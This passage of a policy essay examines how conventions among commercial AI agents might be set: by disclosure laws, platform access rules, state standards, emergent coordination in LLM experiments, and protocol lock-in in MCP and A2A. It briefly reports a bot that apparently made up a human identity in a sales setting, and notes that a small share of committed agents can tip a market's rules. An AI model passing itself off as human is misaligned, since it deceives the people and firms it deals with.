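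Officials have been testing agents too. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) describes a kit that checks which tools an agent used and what data it accessed. The kit was released after reports of agents acting in unintended ways. These measures would help a shop learn who sent an agent and whether it is allowed to pay, but the shop would still have to check for itself whether the agent's claim about a better price elsewhere was true.

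### A duty to disclose in Europe and California

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI when a system is meant to interact with them directly, unless this is obvious. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and a breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. When the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act in November 2025, it did not include this duty, although it did propose giving existing systems more time to meet Article 50's requirement to mark AI-generated content.

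Article 50 protects "natural persons", meaning human beings, so on its plain wording it doesn't cover a GPT agent that writes to a Claude agent. But an agent often can't tell who will read its message. A buyer's agent that contacts a tent shop, for example, might reach a clerk or another agent. The simplest way for the developer to comply is to have the agent identify itself as an AI every time, so a rule meant to protect people could easily become a convention among agents as well.

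Even then, the convention would cover only whether the sender is an AI. Article 50 doesn't require the agent to reveal whom it acts for or how much it may spend. It also doesn't help with the reverse problem that NIST describes, in which an agent uses its owner's login on a shop's website and nobody at the shop reads anything.

A narrower California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead a person about its artificial identity in order to bring about a sale or influence a vote. The law counts companies as persons, so it could conceivably protect a firm whose purchasing agent mistook a bot for a human. But the firm would have to show that somebody intended to mislead it, which may be difficult if the bot made up its human story without instructions, as Anthropic suspects happened in Project Deal.

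### Access to phones under the Digital Markets Act

An agent can't follow a convention with a service it can't reach. The EU's Digital Markets Act deals with this problem for a few very large platforms, known as gatekeepers. For example, Google must give other companies free access to the Android features that its own services use. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do to give competing AI assistants the Android features available to Gemini.

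Suppose a small developer makes a shopping assistant that always tells sellers whom it represents and how long they have to reply. If it can't respond to a spoken command or work inside other apps, while Gemini can, few people will use it, however well it treats sellers. The Digital Markets Act could give the assistant a fair chance, and could also keep any one developer from supplying enough agents to change a convention alone.

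But the Act determines only which companies' assistants get access to a phone. Two assistants with equal access can still follow different conventions about whether a price is final. The Act also lets gatekeepers take necessary measures to protect a phone's security, so Google, rather than a government, could perhaps require every assistant to ask its user before paying, though the rule itself might be good.

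### China's state-led standards

China's government is more closely involved in writing standards than most. A state agency issues the national standards, most of which are voluntary, but some are mandatory. When regulators required labels on AI-generated content, a mandatory standard specified what the labels should look like. The requirement and the standard both took effect on 1 September 2025, so companies didn't have to negotiate a common format or wait for one to become dominant.

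Chinese standards committees have also been drafting national standards for connecting agents, including how agents identify themselves, find one another and exchange messages. According to AsiaOne, Lau told Singapore's parliament that China, the United States and Estonia were exploring trusted identities for agents. If China made such a standard mandatory, rivals such as Alibaba and Tencent would have to use it at once, and neither would have to accept the other's protocol.

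A standard of this kind would identify who is speaking and set the message format. China's Civil Code would still determine whether a seller can withdraw an offer, and the new format would not make bluffs easier to detect. The standard would also burden Chinese companies that have already chosen another protocol. Huawei, whose phone assistant uses A2A, might have to support one protocol at home and another abroad.

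### Slow laws and fast software

The obvious objection is that governments are too slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the duty to disclose took effect more than five years later. Governments can move faster, as IMDA did when it revised its framework within four months, using feedback from more than 60 companies. But that was easier because the framework is voluntary. When a rule carries fines, companies need time to object to it and to prepare.

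Waiting also has risks. *Agent Security RFI*, a response to CAISI's request for comments, predicts that without mature frameworks companies will either be too cautious to use agents or keep using them until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. A law written in the weeks after a disaster would probably be worse than one that took five years to write.

Critics also say that lawmakers write rules for systems that are already outdated. German contract law has a much older version of this problem. An offer made in a live conversation lapses unless the other side accepts at once, while an offer in a letter stands for as long as a reply could be expected. It isn't obvious which rule fits a negotiation between agents. The messages arrive within seconds, as they would on the telephone, but then one agent may wait three hours for a human to approve the price.

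The 1999 American law on electronic agents defines an electronic agent by its ability to act without a person reviewing each step. That definition still fits today's language models, though it was written before they existed. This suggests that lawmakers should describe conduct rather than technology.

Laws can set the aim and leave the method to technical standards. The EU has regulated many products this way since 1985. For example, the law requires toys to be safe, and standards bodies work out details such as how to test for small parts. A company that follows the official standard can presume that it complies with the law in the matters the standard covers. A company that doesn't follow the standard can prove that it complies in another way.

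A similar law for agents might require any agent that quotes a price to make clear whether the price binds the seller, and until when. The IETF or AAIF could then design the message field. Cascade would have to comply even if it had never joined either body, and parliament wouldn't need to amend the law whenever A2A changed. Sellers could still choose not to be bound, but a government that wanted to favour buyers could make firm offers the default, as Germany does.

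Under this approach, a law can't work properly until somebody finishes the standards. European standards bodies fell behind on those for high-risk AI systems, which was a main reason the Commission proposed delaying the parts of the AI Act that cover such systems. Companies that dominate a standards committee could also write details that undermine the law's aim. Hadfield has proposed that governments license private regulators, which would compete for companies' business and lose their licences if they missed government targets. But a regulator would then depend on fees from the companies it oversees, much as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis, so officials would have to check the results themselves.

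### Different rules in different countries

The last major objection is that agents work across borders, while laws usually apply within one country. An agent that sells tents in both Germany and England already faces opposite rules on withdrawing an offer. Software can cope with this better than most salespeople, if it knows which country's law applies. Incompatible demands are harder to handle. If China and Singapore each required agents to register, and neither accepted the other's registry, a small firm might sell in only one of the two countries.

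So far, governments have taken similar positions on agent identity. IMDA and NIST's engineers both want every agent to have its own identity, and Enterprise Security Tech reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its counterparts abroad recommend the same in their guidance. AI institutes from ten countries also meet to agree on evaluation methods, according to Digital Watch. Singapore plans to promote international standards for agents when it chairs the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2027.

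Countries can also agree on binding rules, as they did by treaty for ships that meet at sea. More than 90 have joined the UN convention on international sales, which has a common rule on withdrawing offers. The United Kingdom has not joined, and England and Germany have disagreed about withdrawn offers for more than a century. Countries would probably find it easier to agree on rules about identity, because most honest firms gain from knowing who they are dealing with.

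## What groups of AI agents settle on when nobody sets the rule

Governments, standards bodies and industry foundations would have less to do if agents could find good conventions by themselves. Researchers have tested this mostly with simple games in which agents score points by making the same choice. Agents that interact repeatedly with the same group usually settle on a shared rule quickly. But accidents of wording or training can determine which rule they adopt, and agents from different developers often fail to make the same choice when they first meet.

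### Agents that have never met

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players who can't communicate each pull one of ten levers. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing.

Developers often train agents for such games through self-play, in which one program plays both sides and keeps whatever works. The program soon settles on a lever worth 1, say the fourth, and scores 1 in every round of training. A rival's program does equally well in training but may settle on the seventh. Nothing distinguishes the nine levers, so when the two agents meet (researchers call this cross-play), they match about once in nine rounds and average 0.11. The tenth lever is the only one that stands out, so two agents that each look for a choice a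 stranger could predict will both pull it and score 0.9 every time.

Hu and colleagues designed a training method, other-play, that leads agents to choose the tenth lever. Each agent practises with a copy of itself that sees the nine equivalent levers in a shuffled order. If the agent picks one of those levers, which pay 1, its copy matches it only one time in nine, so the agent learns to pick the tenth lever, which pays 0.9. The method also helped separately trained agents play together in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards.

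But other-play works only if both developers use it, because an agent trained through self-play never pulls the tenth lever, and an other-play agent paired with it scores nothing. Hu and colleagues therefore ask which training method independent designers should agree on, and give the example of self-driving cars from several firms. Their agents need no convention about levers because the developers already share one about training. But Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that other-play can leave several equally good but incompatible choices, in which case the developers also need a common way to break ties.

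Language models might do better, because they can read a description of the game and notice that a choice is arbitrary. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* with a two-player game. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can switch on a light that Bob sees. This loses no points, but the players have never agreed what the light means. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall. Bob then sees the animal, so the pair is sure of 5 points overall.

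If Alice uses the light, she is relying on Bob to read it as she intends. If the chance that he does is *m*, the pair's expected score is 10*m* − 10(1 − *m*) = 20*m* − 10, which is above 5 only if *m* is above 75%. Strangers have little reason to be that confident. Models from different developers often used the light anyway, and their average scores were well below 5, though each pair played only ten games. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro recognised that neither meaning was more natural but still decided that a light meant "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, thought "dog" was the natural reading.

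Hayler and colleagues also varied how much reasoning some newer models did before choosing. The table gives the share of games in which each model, playing Alice, removed the wall:

| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| **Grok 4.5** | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped Claude a great deal, helped GPT very little, and made some older models do worse. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall. So a model's general ability is a poor predictor of how it will treat unfamiliar agents, and better models alone may not solve the problem.

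Knowing that its partner is the same model doesn't necessarily help an agent either. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that it was playing with a copy of itself, it removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. Instead, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal it had seen.

When the researchers asked models to write programs to play the game, many relied on alphabetical order. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat). Two agents reading the same shop's website in different languages could therefore follow the same rule and still make different choices.

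In this particular game, a short written principle was enough. Hayler and colleagues told every agent to avoid choices that depend on an arbitrary convention, and the agents then consistently removed the wall and scored 5. But somebody had to write that principle and give it to all of them. The researchers assume that rival developers could agree to do this, while people who trust agents to find their own rules hope to avoid needing such an agreement.

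The same principle lowered scores when agents could learn from each other. In a ten-round version of the game, with each model paired with itself, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 83 without the principle. With it, both scored 50, because they kept choosing the safe option instead of working out what a signal meant. A retailer's agent that orders from the same supplier every week can also learn from repeated dealings and may need little help, while an agent choosing between four unknown tent suppliers has no earlier dealings to learn from.

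### When agents disagree about what is fair

The players in these games want the same outcome. Buyers and sellers often don't, and a rule that one developer considers fair may look unfair to another. Suppose that a firm-offer rule is worth 4 to the buyer and 1 to the seller, that a confirmation rule is worth 2 to each, and that a mismatch is worth nothing. These payoffs come from Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, who use them for a more abstract game. Three well-known ideas of fairness give three different answers:

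| What the agents should maximise | Recommended rule | Buyer gets | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The total** | Firm offers | 4 | 1 |
| **The payoff of whoever gets less** | Confirmation | 2 | 2 |
| **The two payoffs multiplied together** | A shared coin toss between the two rules | 3 on average | 1.5 on average |

None of these ideas favours buyers or sellers as such, since each would lead to the same result if the two swapped places. A well-meaning developer could choose any of them. But if the buyer's agent maximises the total and the seller's agent tries to help whoever gets less, they will choose different rules and both get nothing.

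Stastny and colleagues trained simple agents by trial and error, then paired agents that had trained separately. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the pairs usually cooperated. In games with several reasonable ways to share the gains, agents with the same idea of fairness did slightly worse than in training, and agents with different ideas did much worse. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, some agents treated their partner's attempt at a fairer split as cheating and punished it. A Claude agent and a GPT agent could similarly fail to cooperate if they misread each other's caution.

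The researchers then made agents more flexible by giving each a list of acceptable ideas of fairness. If an agent noticed its partner following a different idea, it picked again from its own list before punishing anyone. Cooperation now failed only when the two lists did not overlap. But flexible agents were easy to exploit. In the example above, a seller's agent that accepts either rule will end up with 1 whenever it meets a buyer's agent that insists on firm offers. Each developer therefore has a reason to make its agents stubborn, and if they all do, many deals will fail.

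These agents were far simpler than language models, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, some evidence suggests that language models differ in what they will accept. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had twelve small open models play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. The average offer ranged from 20 to 60 points across models. Two models rejected nearly every offer, although accepting always earned more points. In a version where rejecting an offer earned 40 points, another model still accepted offers of 10. Each model played only against itself, so Bin Tareaf didn't measure how often a generous model and a demanding one would fail to agree.

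### How a group comes to share a name

The naming game tests whether a whole group can form a convention when its members meet only in pairs. It works as follows:

1. The experimenter picks two agents at random and shows both the same set of possible names.
2. Each agent picks a name without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't.
4. Each agent remembers its last few rounds, and the experimenter picks another pair.

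Two agents choosing at random from ten names match in one round out of ten on average. Any name would work equally well, as in Lewis's account of convention, and the agents get no reward for group-wide agreement. Human groups playing this game have settled on one name when anyone could meet anyone. When people could meet only a few fixed neighbours, different names survived in different parts of the group.

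In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) replaced the people with language models from Meta and Anthropic. Each group consisted of 24 to 200 copies of a single model. Agents gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The groups came to share one name, even though each agent could see only its own choices and its partners'. This is good evidence for one part of the argument from spontaneous order, that agents can form a convention without anyone organising it.

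The groups also had biases that their members lacked. An agent with no memory might choose between two names equally often, yet its group would settle on one of them far more often than the other. In an invented example, agents start by choosing names A and B equally often. Half the pairs match, and those agents keep their names. In the other half, agents that said A repeat it 70% of the time, while agents that said B repeat it 60% of the time and otherwise switch to A. Now 55% of the agents in mismatched pairs say A, which raises A's share of the whole group from 50% to 52.5%. The agents then meet A slightly more often than B, and the gap can keep growing.

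A later study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), examined this effect across models and group sizes by having groups choose between pairs of words such as "her" and "his". Groups of 24 agents based on Qwen or Phi tended to settle on "her", while groups based on GPT-4o or Llama tended to settle on "his", although single agents of all four models had almost the same initial preferences. Groups sometimes reversed their members' individual preferences. For example, a single Llama agent favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to choose "gay".

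Larger groups were more predictable. In one comparison where GPT-4o groups chose between the words "White" and "African", the smallest groups settled on "African" in 63% of runs and the largest did so in every run. A developer that tests only one or a few agents could therefore miss what thousands of copies will do. If agents settle on offer rules the way they settled on these words, two developers' agents could already have firm but opposite conventions when they first meet.

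### Whether the models were repeating what they had read

Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected in 2025 that language models' training data includes descriptions of coordination games. When they gave a model the naming game's instructions, it identified the type of game, recommended repeating a choice that had worked, and predicted that players would quickly converge. On this view, the agents may only have been reproducing a result from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also considered it trivial that an agent would reuse a name after a successful match.

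Flint Ashery and the other two researchers pointed out in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that knowing the game doesn't tell an agent which name the group will choose. The models they questioned also answered as if they were playing against one opponent, not a population. If every agent had kept the first name that worked, different pairs would have kept different names and the group would have stayed divided. They added that a memorised script couldn't explain why a few stubborn agents could overturn an established name, or why, without any such pressure, some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned a name that everyone was using.

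This reply is persuasive about how names spread, but Bin Tareaf's experiments suggest that groups of identical models have an advantage that mixed groups might lack, because their agents start with the same favourite name. Six of the twelve models tested formed a convention as quickly as the test could detect one. In the five whose early rounds Bin Tareaf could check, the first twenty pairs all matched on the first name in the list, so the agents hardly needed to negotiate.

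Bin Tareaf then gave each agent the names in a different order. The five models now took between 75 and 129 rounds, or roughly six to eleven per agent, and copies of all five still settled on the same name. Agreement was harder to reach, but a shared bias towards certain names still helped. Another model reached agreement in only two of three runs. A model's ability to recognise the experiments when asked about them did not predict its behaviour.

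It may not matter to a company whether its agents invented a convention or learned it in training, as long as the agents they deal with follow it too. But agents from rival developers may follow different conventions, as the groups that chose "her" and "his" suggest.

### How small a minority can change the rule

Some of these experiments also test how easily a group can change its convention. Once everyone uses one name, the researchers add agents that always use another. The critical mass is the smallest share of these agents that makes the rest switch. In an experiment with people, it was between 21% and 25%. Among the language models that Flint Ashery and colleagues tested, it ranged from 2% to 67%.

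If a developer makes all its agents insist on the confirmation rule, they will put the same kind of pressure on everyone they deal with as an attacker's committed agents would. In Young's theory, the number of agents needed to overturn a rule depends on how much agents benefit from each rule. But in the naming game, agents benefit equally from every name, and the number needed still varies greatly.

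In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues measured the critical mass for many pairs of names, including words for emotions, colours and shapes. They used four open models and a mathematical model of how very large groups of copies of those models would behave. In groups based on a DeepSeek model, 3% of agents were enough to replace one name with another, but changing back took more than 63%. For another pair, the figures were 21% and 29%. Groups abandoned some names even without any committed agents, and no minority promoting those names, however large, could bring them back.

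So how hard it is to overturn a group's convention can depend heavily on the alternative. If two rules about offers were as unevenly matched as the most lopsided pair, a company running 3% of the agents could move the whole market to the rule it prefers. Buyers who disliked that rule would then need most of the market on their side to reverse the change.

An intermediate rule can make a change easier. In one example, 17% of the agents in a group based on Qwen had to be committed to move the group directly from one name to another. A committed group of only 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third name, which unsettled the old one, and then switching to its real target. If the committed agents promoted the third name for too long, it could take over instead. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate name required less total commitment than the direct route, but a test limited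 to direct challenges could still miss this weakness.

Bin Tareaf's comparison gives another reason not to apply the human figure to AI agents. Critical mass could be estimated for seven of the twelve models, and none was in the human range of 21% to 25%. Two models changed their convention when 20% of agents were committed, two needed 30% and three needed 40%. These estimates are rough because the experiment tested only a few minority sizes. Of the other five models, two kept their convention even when 40% of agents were committed, two never formed one, and one wasn't given this test. Prompt format could also matter. When Bin Tareaf described an agent's character in a table instead of a sentence, one model went from forming a convention in 90% of runs to never forming one.

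All these experiments let any agent meet any other. Real markets are less even, since a large marketplace deals with a great many customers and a small shop with a few. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated between 1,000 and 100,000 agents connected in different ways, using recorded patterns of choice from four language models. In networks of 10,000 agents, the median critical mass depended heavily on where the committed agents were:

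| Position of the committed agents | Network with well-connected hubs | More even network |
|---|---|---|
| **Best-connected agents** | 3% | 6% |
| **Random agents** | 16% | 13% |
| **Least-connected agents** | 35% | 15% |

In the network with hubs, changing the convention took about a sixth as many committed agents when they were the best-connected ones as when they were chosen at random. Leaving agents unregulated may therefore not spread power widely. A marketplace whose agents deal with thousands of buyers and sellers could set the rule for everyone while running a small fraction of the agents, and it would probably choose a rule that suited it.

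The shape of the network also occasionally determined which word won. GPT-4o groups usually chose "she" over "he" when all the agents could meet each other, but large groups in which each agent had only four contacts usually chose "he". Groups in sparse networks also took up to twelve times as long to agree. Groups based on Llama often behaved differently from the rest, so these patterns may not hold for other models.

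In some circumstances, even a very small minority may be able to change a group's convention, given enough time. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents that copy the majority of their neighbours, along with a minority of committed agents that move around the network. In many of the simulations, the minority's convention always took over eventually. Language models don't follow such a simple rule, but a persistent developer's agents could similarly keep reaching new customers.

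### What the games leave out

The biggest difference between the naming game and commerce is that in the game no name is better than another. A group that settles on "his" instead of "her" loses no points, whereas a market that settles on a poor offer rule could cost buyers money on every order. The experiments can therefore show that agents reach agreement, but not that they choose a good rule, and the case for leaving conventions to agents depends on both.

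Most of the groups were also made up of copies of one model. Many of these models were small enough to run on a single graphics card, and even the largest were well behind the current leaders. The agents usually remembered only three to five rounds, while a company's purchasing agent could search years of records. They also couldn't talk to each other, although talking first should help agents agree when neither side gains by lying.

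*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) had 32 models from various developers try to solve mazes in pairs. The partners could talk, but each saw only part of the maze. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues note that most earlier studies used identical models or only a few combinations. Many models that did well alone did much worse with a partner, sometimes even when the partner was a copy of the same model. Results often improved when the stronger model went first. These findings suggest that conversation doesn't guarantee coordination between agents from different developers. However, the partners shared a goal, so the experiment can't show how agents would settle a conflict over money.

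In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models bargain as buyers and sellers of consumer goods. Some models got much better deals than others, and agents sometimes overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. In Vaccaro's large negotiation competition, warm agents generally did better, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. These results show which agents do well under given rules, but they are weaker evidence of what rules a mixed market would adopt.

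Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, comes closer to showing a habit that nobody chose. Customers' agents search for businesses, compare offers and pay. All the models tested strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Businesses facing such customers would have good reason to compete on speed rather than price or quality. The tent prototype prevents this only because people wrote a rule to wait for every final offer.

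A better test would put agents from several leading developers in one market, with their usual instructions, and have them trade for many weeks. The researchers would not specify when an offer becomes binding. They would set the costs so that one rule produced the most total value but some agents still had reason to prefer another. A few agents would run large marketplaces, and the rest would represent shops and individual buyers. The agents could talk, keep records and refuse to deal with anyone they distrusted. In a second set of markets, the researchers would publish a default rule at the start to measure how much this outside help adds.

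The researchers would need to run each version many times, varying the share of agents from each developer and the words and languages used to describe the options. They should record how many deals failed before a rule emerged, how the gains were divided, and how many committed agents it took to change the rule afterwards. If mixed groups usually found the more valuable rule, and small buyers did about as well as they did under the published default, the case for leaving agents alone would be much stronger. If the winning rule mostly depended on which developer had the most agents, which marketplace had the most customers or which option came first in the instructions, those factors would be setting the market's rule even though nobody had chosen them to do so.

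## Whether a poor early choice can be undone

If an accident of wording or the size of one developer does settle a market's rule, the harm from a bad rule depends on how hard it is to replace. A bad rule does little harm if it lasts a year, but the risk of one lasting for decades would be a strong reason to choose carefully at the start, even if that takes longer. Economists call such long persistence lock-in, meaning that users stay with an inferior standard because no one gains by switching alone.

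### A market of 100 firms

Suppose 100 firms use the same standard for their agents. Each gets a benefit equal to the standard's quality plus 1 for every other firm that uses it. Their standard has a quality of 10, so each firm gets 10 + 99 = 109. Somebody then publishes a new standard with a quality of 40. If every firm switched to it, each would get 40 + 99 = 139. But a firm that switches alone falls from 109 to 40, because no other firm uses the new standard.

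If *k* firms move together, each gets 40 + (*k* − 1), or 39 + *k*. That is more than 109 only if *k* is at least 71, so 70 firms could move on the same day and be no better off. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes staying with the old technology as a Nash equilibrium, since nobody gains by switching alone, but not a Pareto-efficient one, since everyone could be better off.

A smaller group could start the change by accepting a temporary loss. Once 35 firms have moved, any other firm gets 75 by joining them and 74 by staying, so the rest should follow one by one. Until they do, each of the 35 gets only 74.

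Suppose a converter lets firms on different standards deal with each other but preserves only half the benefit. If *k* firms move together, each gets 40 + (*k* − 1) + (100 − *k*)/2, or 89 + *k*/2. This is more than 109 once *k* reaches 41.

| | No converter | Converter that preserves half the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **What a firm gets if it moves alone** | 40 | 89.5 |
| **Firms that must move together to gain at once** | 71 | 41 |
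| **Firms that must move before others want to follow** | 35 | 20 |

With a converter that preserved 70% of the benefit, a single firm would gain by moving alone.

But a converter that helps a change begin can also keep it from finishing, because it makes staying behind more comfortable. Say that 71 firms have moved and that moving costs each remaining firm 60. Without a converter, a firm that joins the majority goes from 38 to 111, a gain of 73, so moving is worthwhile. With the half-benefit converter, it goes from 73.5 to 125, a gain of only 51.5, which is less than the cost of moving.

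### The dispute over the typewriter keyboard

Economists disagree about how often markets get stuck like this, and they have argued mostly about typewriters. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) started the argument with the QWERTY keyboard. Its inventor arrived at the layout by trial and error, partly to stop the metal typebars from jamming. By the 1890s there were machines that didn't jam, and some had a more sensible keyboard, with ten letters in the main row that can spell over 70% of English words. QWERTY won anyway, from a small lead of probably no more than about 5,000 machines in the United States at the start of the 1880s.

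David gave three reasons why QWERTY persisted. A typewriter was useful only to someone who knew its layout. Each new QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines a better purchase, which gave the next typist more reason to learn the layout. And typists could not easily unlearn what they knew, while manufacturers could rearrange the keys quite cheaply, so the manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists' habits.

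In W. Brian Arthur's general theory, two groups of buyers arrive in random order. One group prefers technology A and the other prefers B, but both technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. If enough buyers who prefer A happen to arrive early, A gets so far ahead that every later buyer chooses it, including those who would have preferred B. An observer who knew everything about the two technologies still couldn't predict which would win.

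Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. The main evidence against QWERTY was a wartime US Navy experiment in which switching to a layout patented by August Dvorak supposedly repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis eventually found a copy of the Navy's report at the headquarters of a group that promotes Dvorak's layout.

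*Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes flaws in a Navy experiment comparing the Dvorak and QWERTY keyboard layouts. Fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout improved by 75%, while 18 who had extra QWERTY training improved by 28%. But the Navy's report compared the Dvorak group's first test with its last. For the QWERTY group, it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which cut that group's measured improvement by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran the experiment.

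A later test for the US government's General Services Administration had the opposite result. Ten typists practising Dvorak's layout for four hours a day needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who practised on QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found that QWERTY had faced real competition. In 1889, a typist on a rival keyboard typed 142 words a minute for five minutes.

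This seriously weakens QWERTY as an example of a costly mistake, but it weakens the theory much less. If the new standard in the model had a quality of 12 instead of 40, all 100 firms would still stay where they were, but each would lose only 2 by doing so. QWERTY's survival is therefore little evidence of whether a market can escape a standard that is much worse than the alternative. The government's test also showed that changing an existing habit takes considerable effort, in this case more than 100 hours of practice.

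Liebowitz and Margolis also object that theories of lock-in leave out entrepreneurs who profit from ending it. The model supports this objection. The first 35 firms to move lose 35 each, or 1,225 in total, while a complete change gains the market 3,000, so a company that owned the new standard could pay the early movers and recover the money later. But nobody can charge for using an open protocol such as MCP, so somebody would need another reason to pay them. David argued in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that critics had misunderstood the theory's implications for policy, which he considered "more subtle" than they presumed.

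### How slowly the internet replaced insecure protocols

The internet offers better evidence than the typewriter, because in several cases engineers broadly agreed that the new protocol was an improvement. Bucknall and colleagues collected four of these:

| | What it adds | Published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HTTPS** | Encryption between a website and its visitors | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017 |
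| **IPv6** | A much larger supply of internet addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users in October 2026 |
| **DNSSEC** | Proof that a website's name leads to the right address | 2005 | Below 10% |
| **RPKI** | Proof that a network may announce a route to certain addresses | 2012 | Reached about 50% only recently |

IPv6 comes closest to the model. A device that has only an IPv6 address can't communicate directly with one that has only an older IPv4 address, so early adopters had to run both systems and gained little until others joined. Engineers also found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which made it easier to stay with IPv4.

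HTTPS is different, because a website could offer encryption without losing any visitors. But the site had to buy and install a certificate, which proves its identity to browsers, while its visitors got most of the benefit. Even experts found certificates hard to install. For years, sites used HTTPS mainly for financial transactions, where the payment card industry required it.

Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with finally making HTTPS widespread. A service called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates and automated most of the work. Browsers began to warn people about unencrypted sites. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. These changes overlapped, so it's hard to say how much each contributed, but none required most websites to agree on a date. A few browser companies could give millions of sites a reason to adopt HTTPS,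 and AI developers could give sellers a reason to follow a rule by having their agents warn users about those that broke it.

Some changes to the internet have been quick. When ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, its operators permanently disabled the old protocol, so everyone who wanted to stay connected had to switch. No one could turn off IPv4 like that today. More recently, a few large operators accounted for much of the early use of TLS 1.3, a newer version of the encryption behind HTTPS, according to *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026). Network effects can delay a change for decades, but the delay is much shorter when a few organisations control most of the traffic.

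### What MCP and A2A have managed to change

MCP already has a small version of the HTTPS problem. An agent's application has to register when it first connects to a server that requires a login, and since March 2025 MCP has let it do so automatically. This is convenient, but many server developers lacked the expertise to set it up safely. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in this kind of registration on 96.6% of the 119 servers it tested. Some of the flaws it found could help an attacker take over a user's account.

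Zhou and colleagues calculated that percentage only from MCP servers that advertised automatic registration. They found 1,118 such servers among the 2,428 that used the same authorisation system. The study therefore shows that developers who offered automatic registration usually got something wrong, but not how common the problem is among servers that register applications in other ways.

In November 2025 MCP's maintainers began to recommend a safer method, in which the application publishes a description of itself at a web address, but they kept the old method as a fallback for existing software. In July 2026 they formally marked the old method for removal (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under MCP's rules, removal normally takes at least twelve more months, although an exception allows ninety days. A method that many developers got wrong from the start will therefore probably survive until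 at least the summer of 2027. That is much quicker than the move to HTTPS, but servers that still accept the old method remain exposed in the meantime.

A second case is less clear. In April 2026 the company OX Security reported a weakness in the way MCP starts programs on a user's own computer. Bucknall and colleagues explain that one proposed fix would have prevented every existing server of this type from starting until its author published additional information. Anthropic denied that MCP was at fault and said that application developers were responsible for safeguards. Compatibility may have influenced the decision, but it wasn't the reason Anthropic gave.

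The best evidence against lock-in is that both main protocols have since broken compatibility with their earlier versions. MCP's July 2026 version dropped sessions and the opening exchange that set them up, so a client that supports only this version can't use a server that supports only older ones. Model Context Protocol said this change needed a "clean break". A2A 1.0 renamed its main operations and changed how software labels the parts of a message, as Ghumare describes, so programs written for version 0.3 couldn't read the new messages without help. A2A's break is less surprising than MCP's because developers generally expect such changes while a version number begins with zero.

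Several large providers supported the new version of MCP within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. GitHub, which hosts software projects, no longer had to write to a database whenever a client connected or read from it at every request. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest (and inspired mcp-explorer and datasette-mcp)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported building three implementations in the first week.

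They could move so quickly because the old version kept working. Sun (2026), in *Safely Rolling Out the July 28 MCP Update with agentgateway*, upgraded a simple server just by installing a newer software library, and it could then serve both old and new clients. But when Sun sent a small share of traffic to the new server, 20 of 100 requests from an old-style test client failed because they reached a machine that didn't recognise their session, though an ordinary client would have tried again. A2A's official libraries also have a mode for version 0.3, but they came out at different times, with the JavaScript one released four months after the specification was final.

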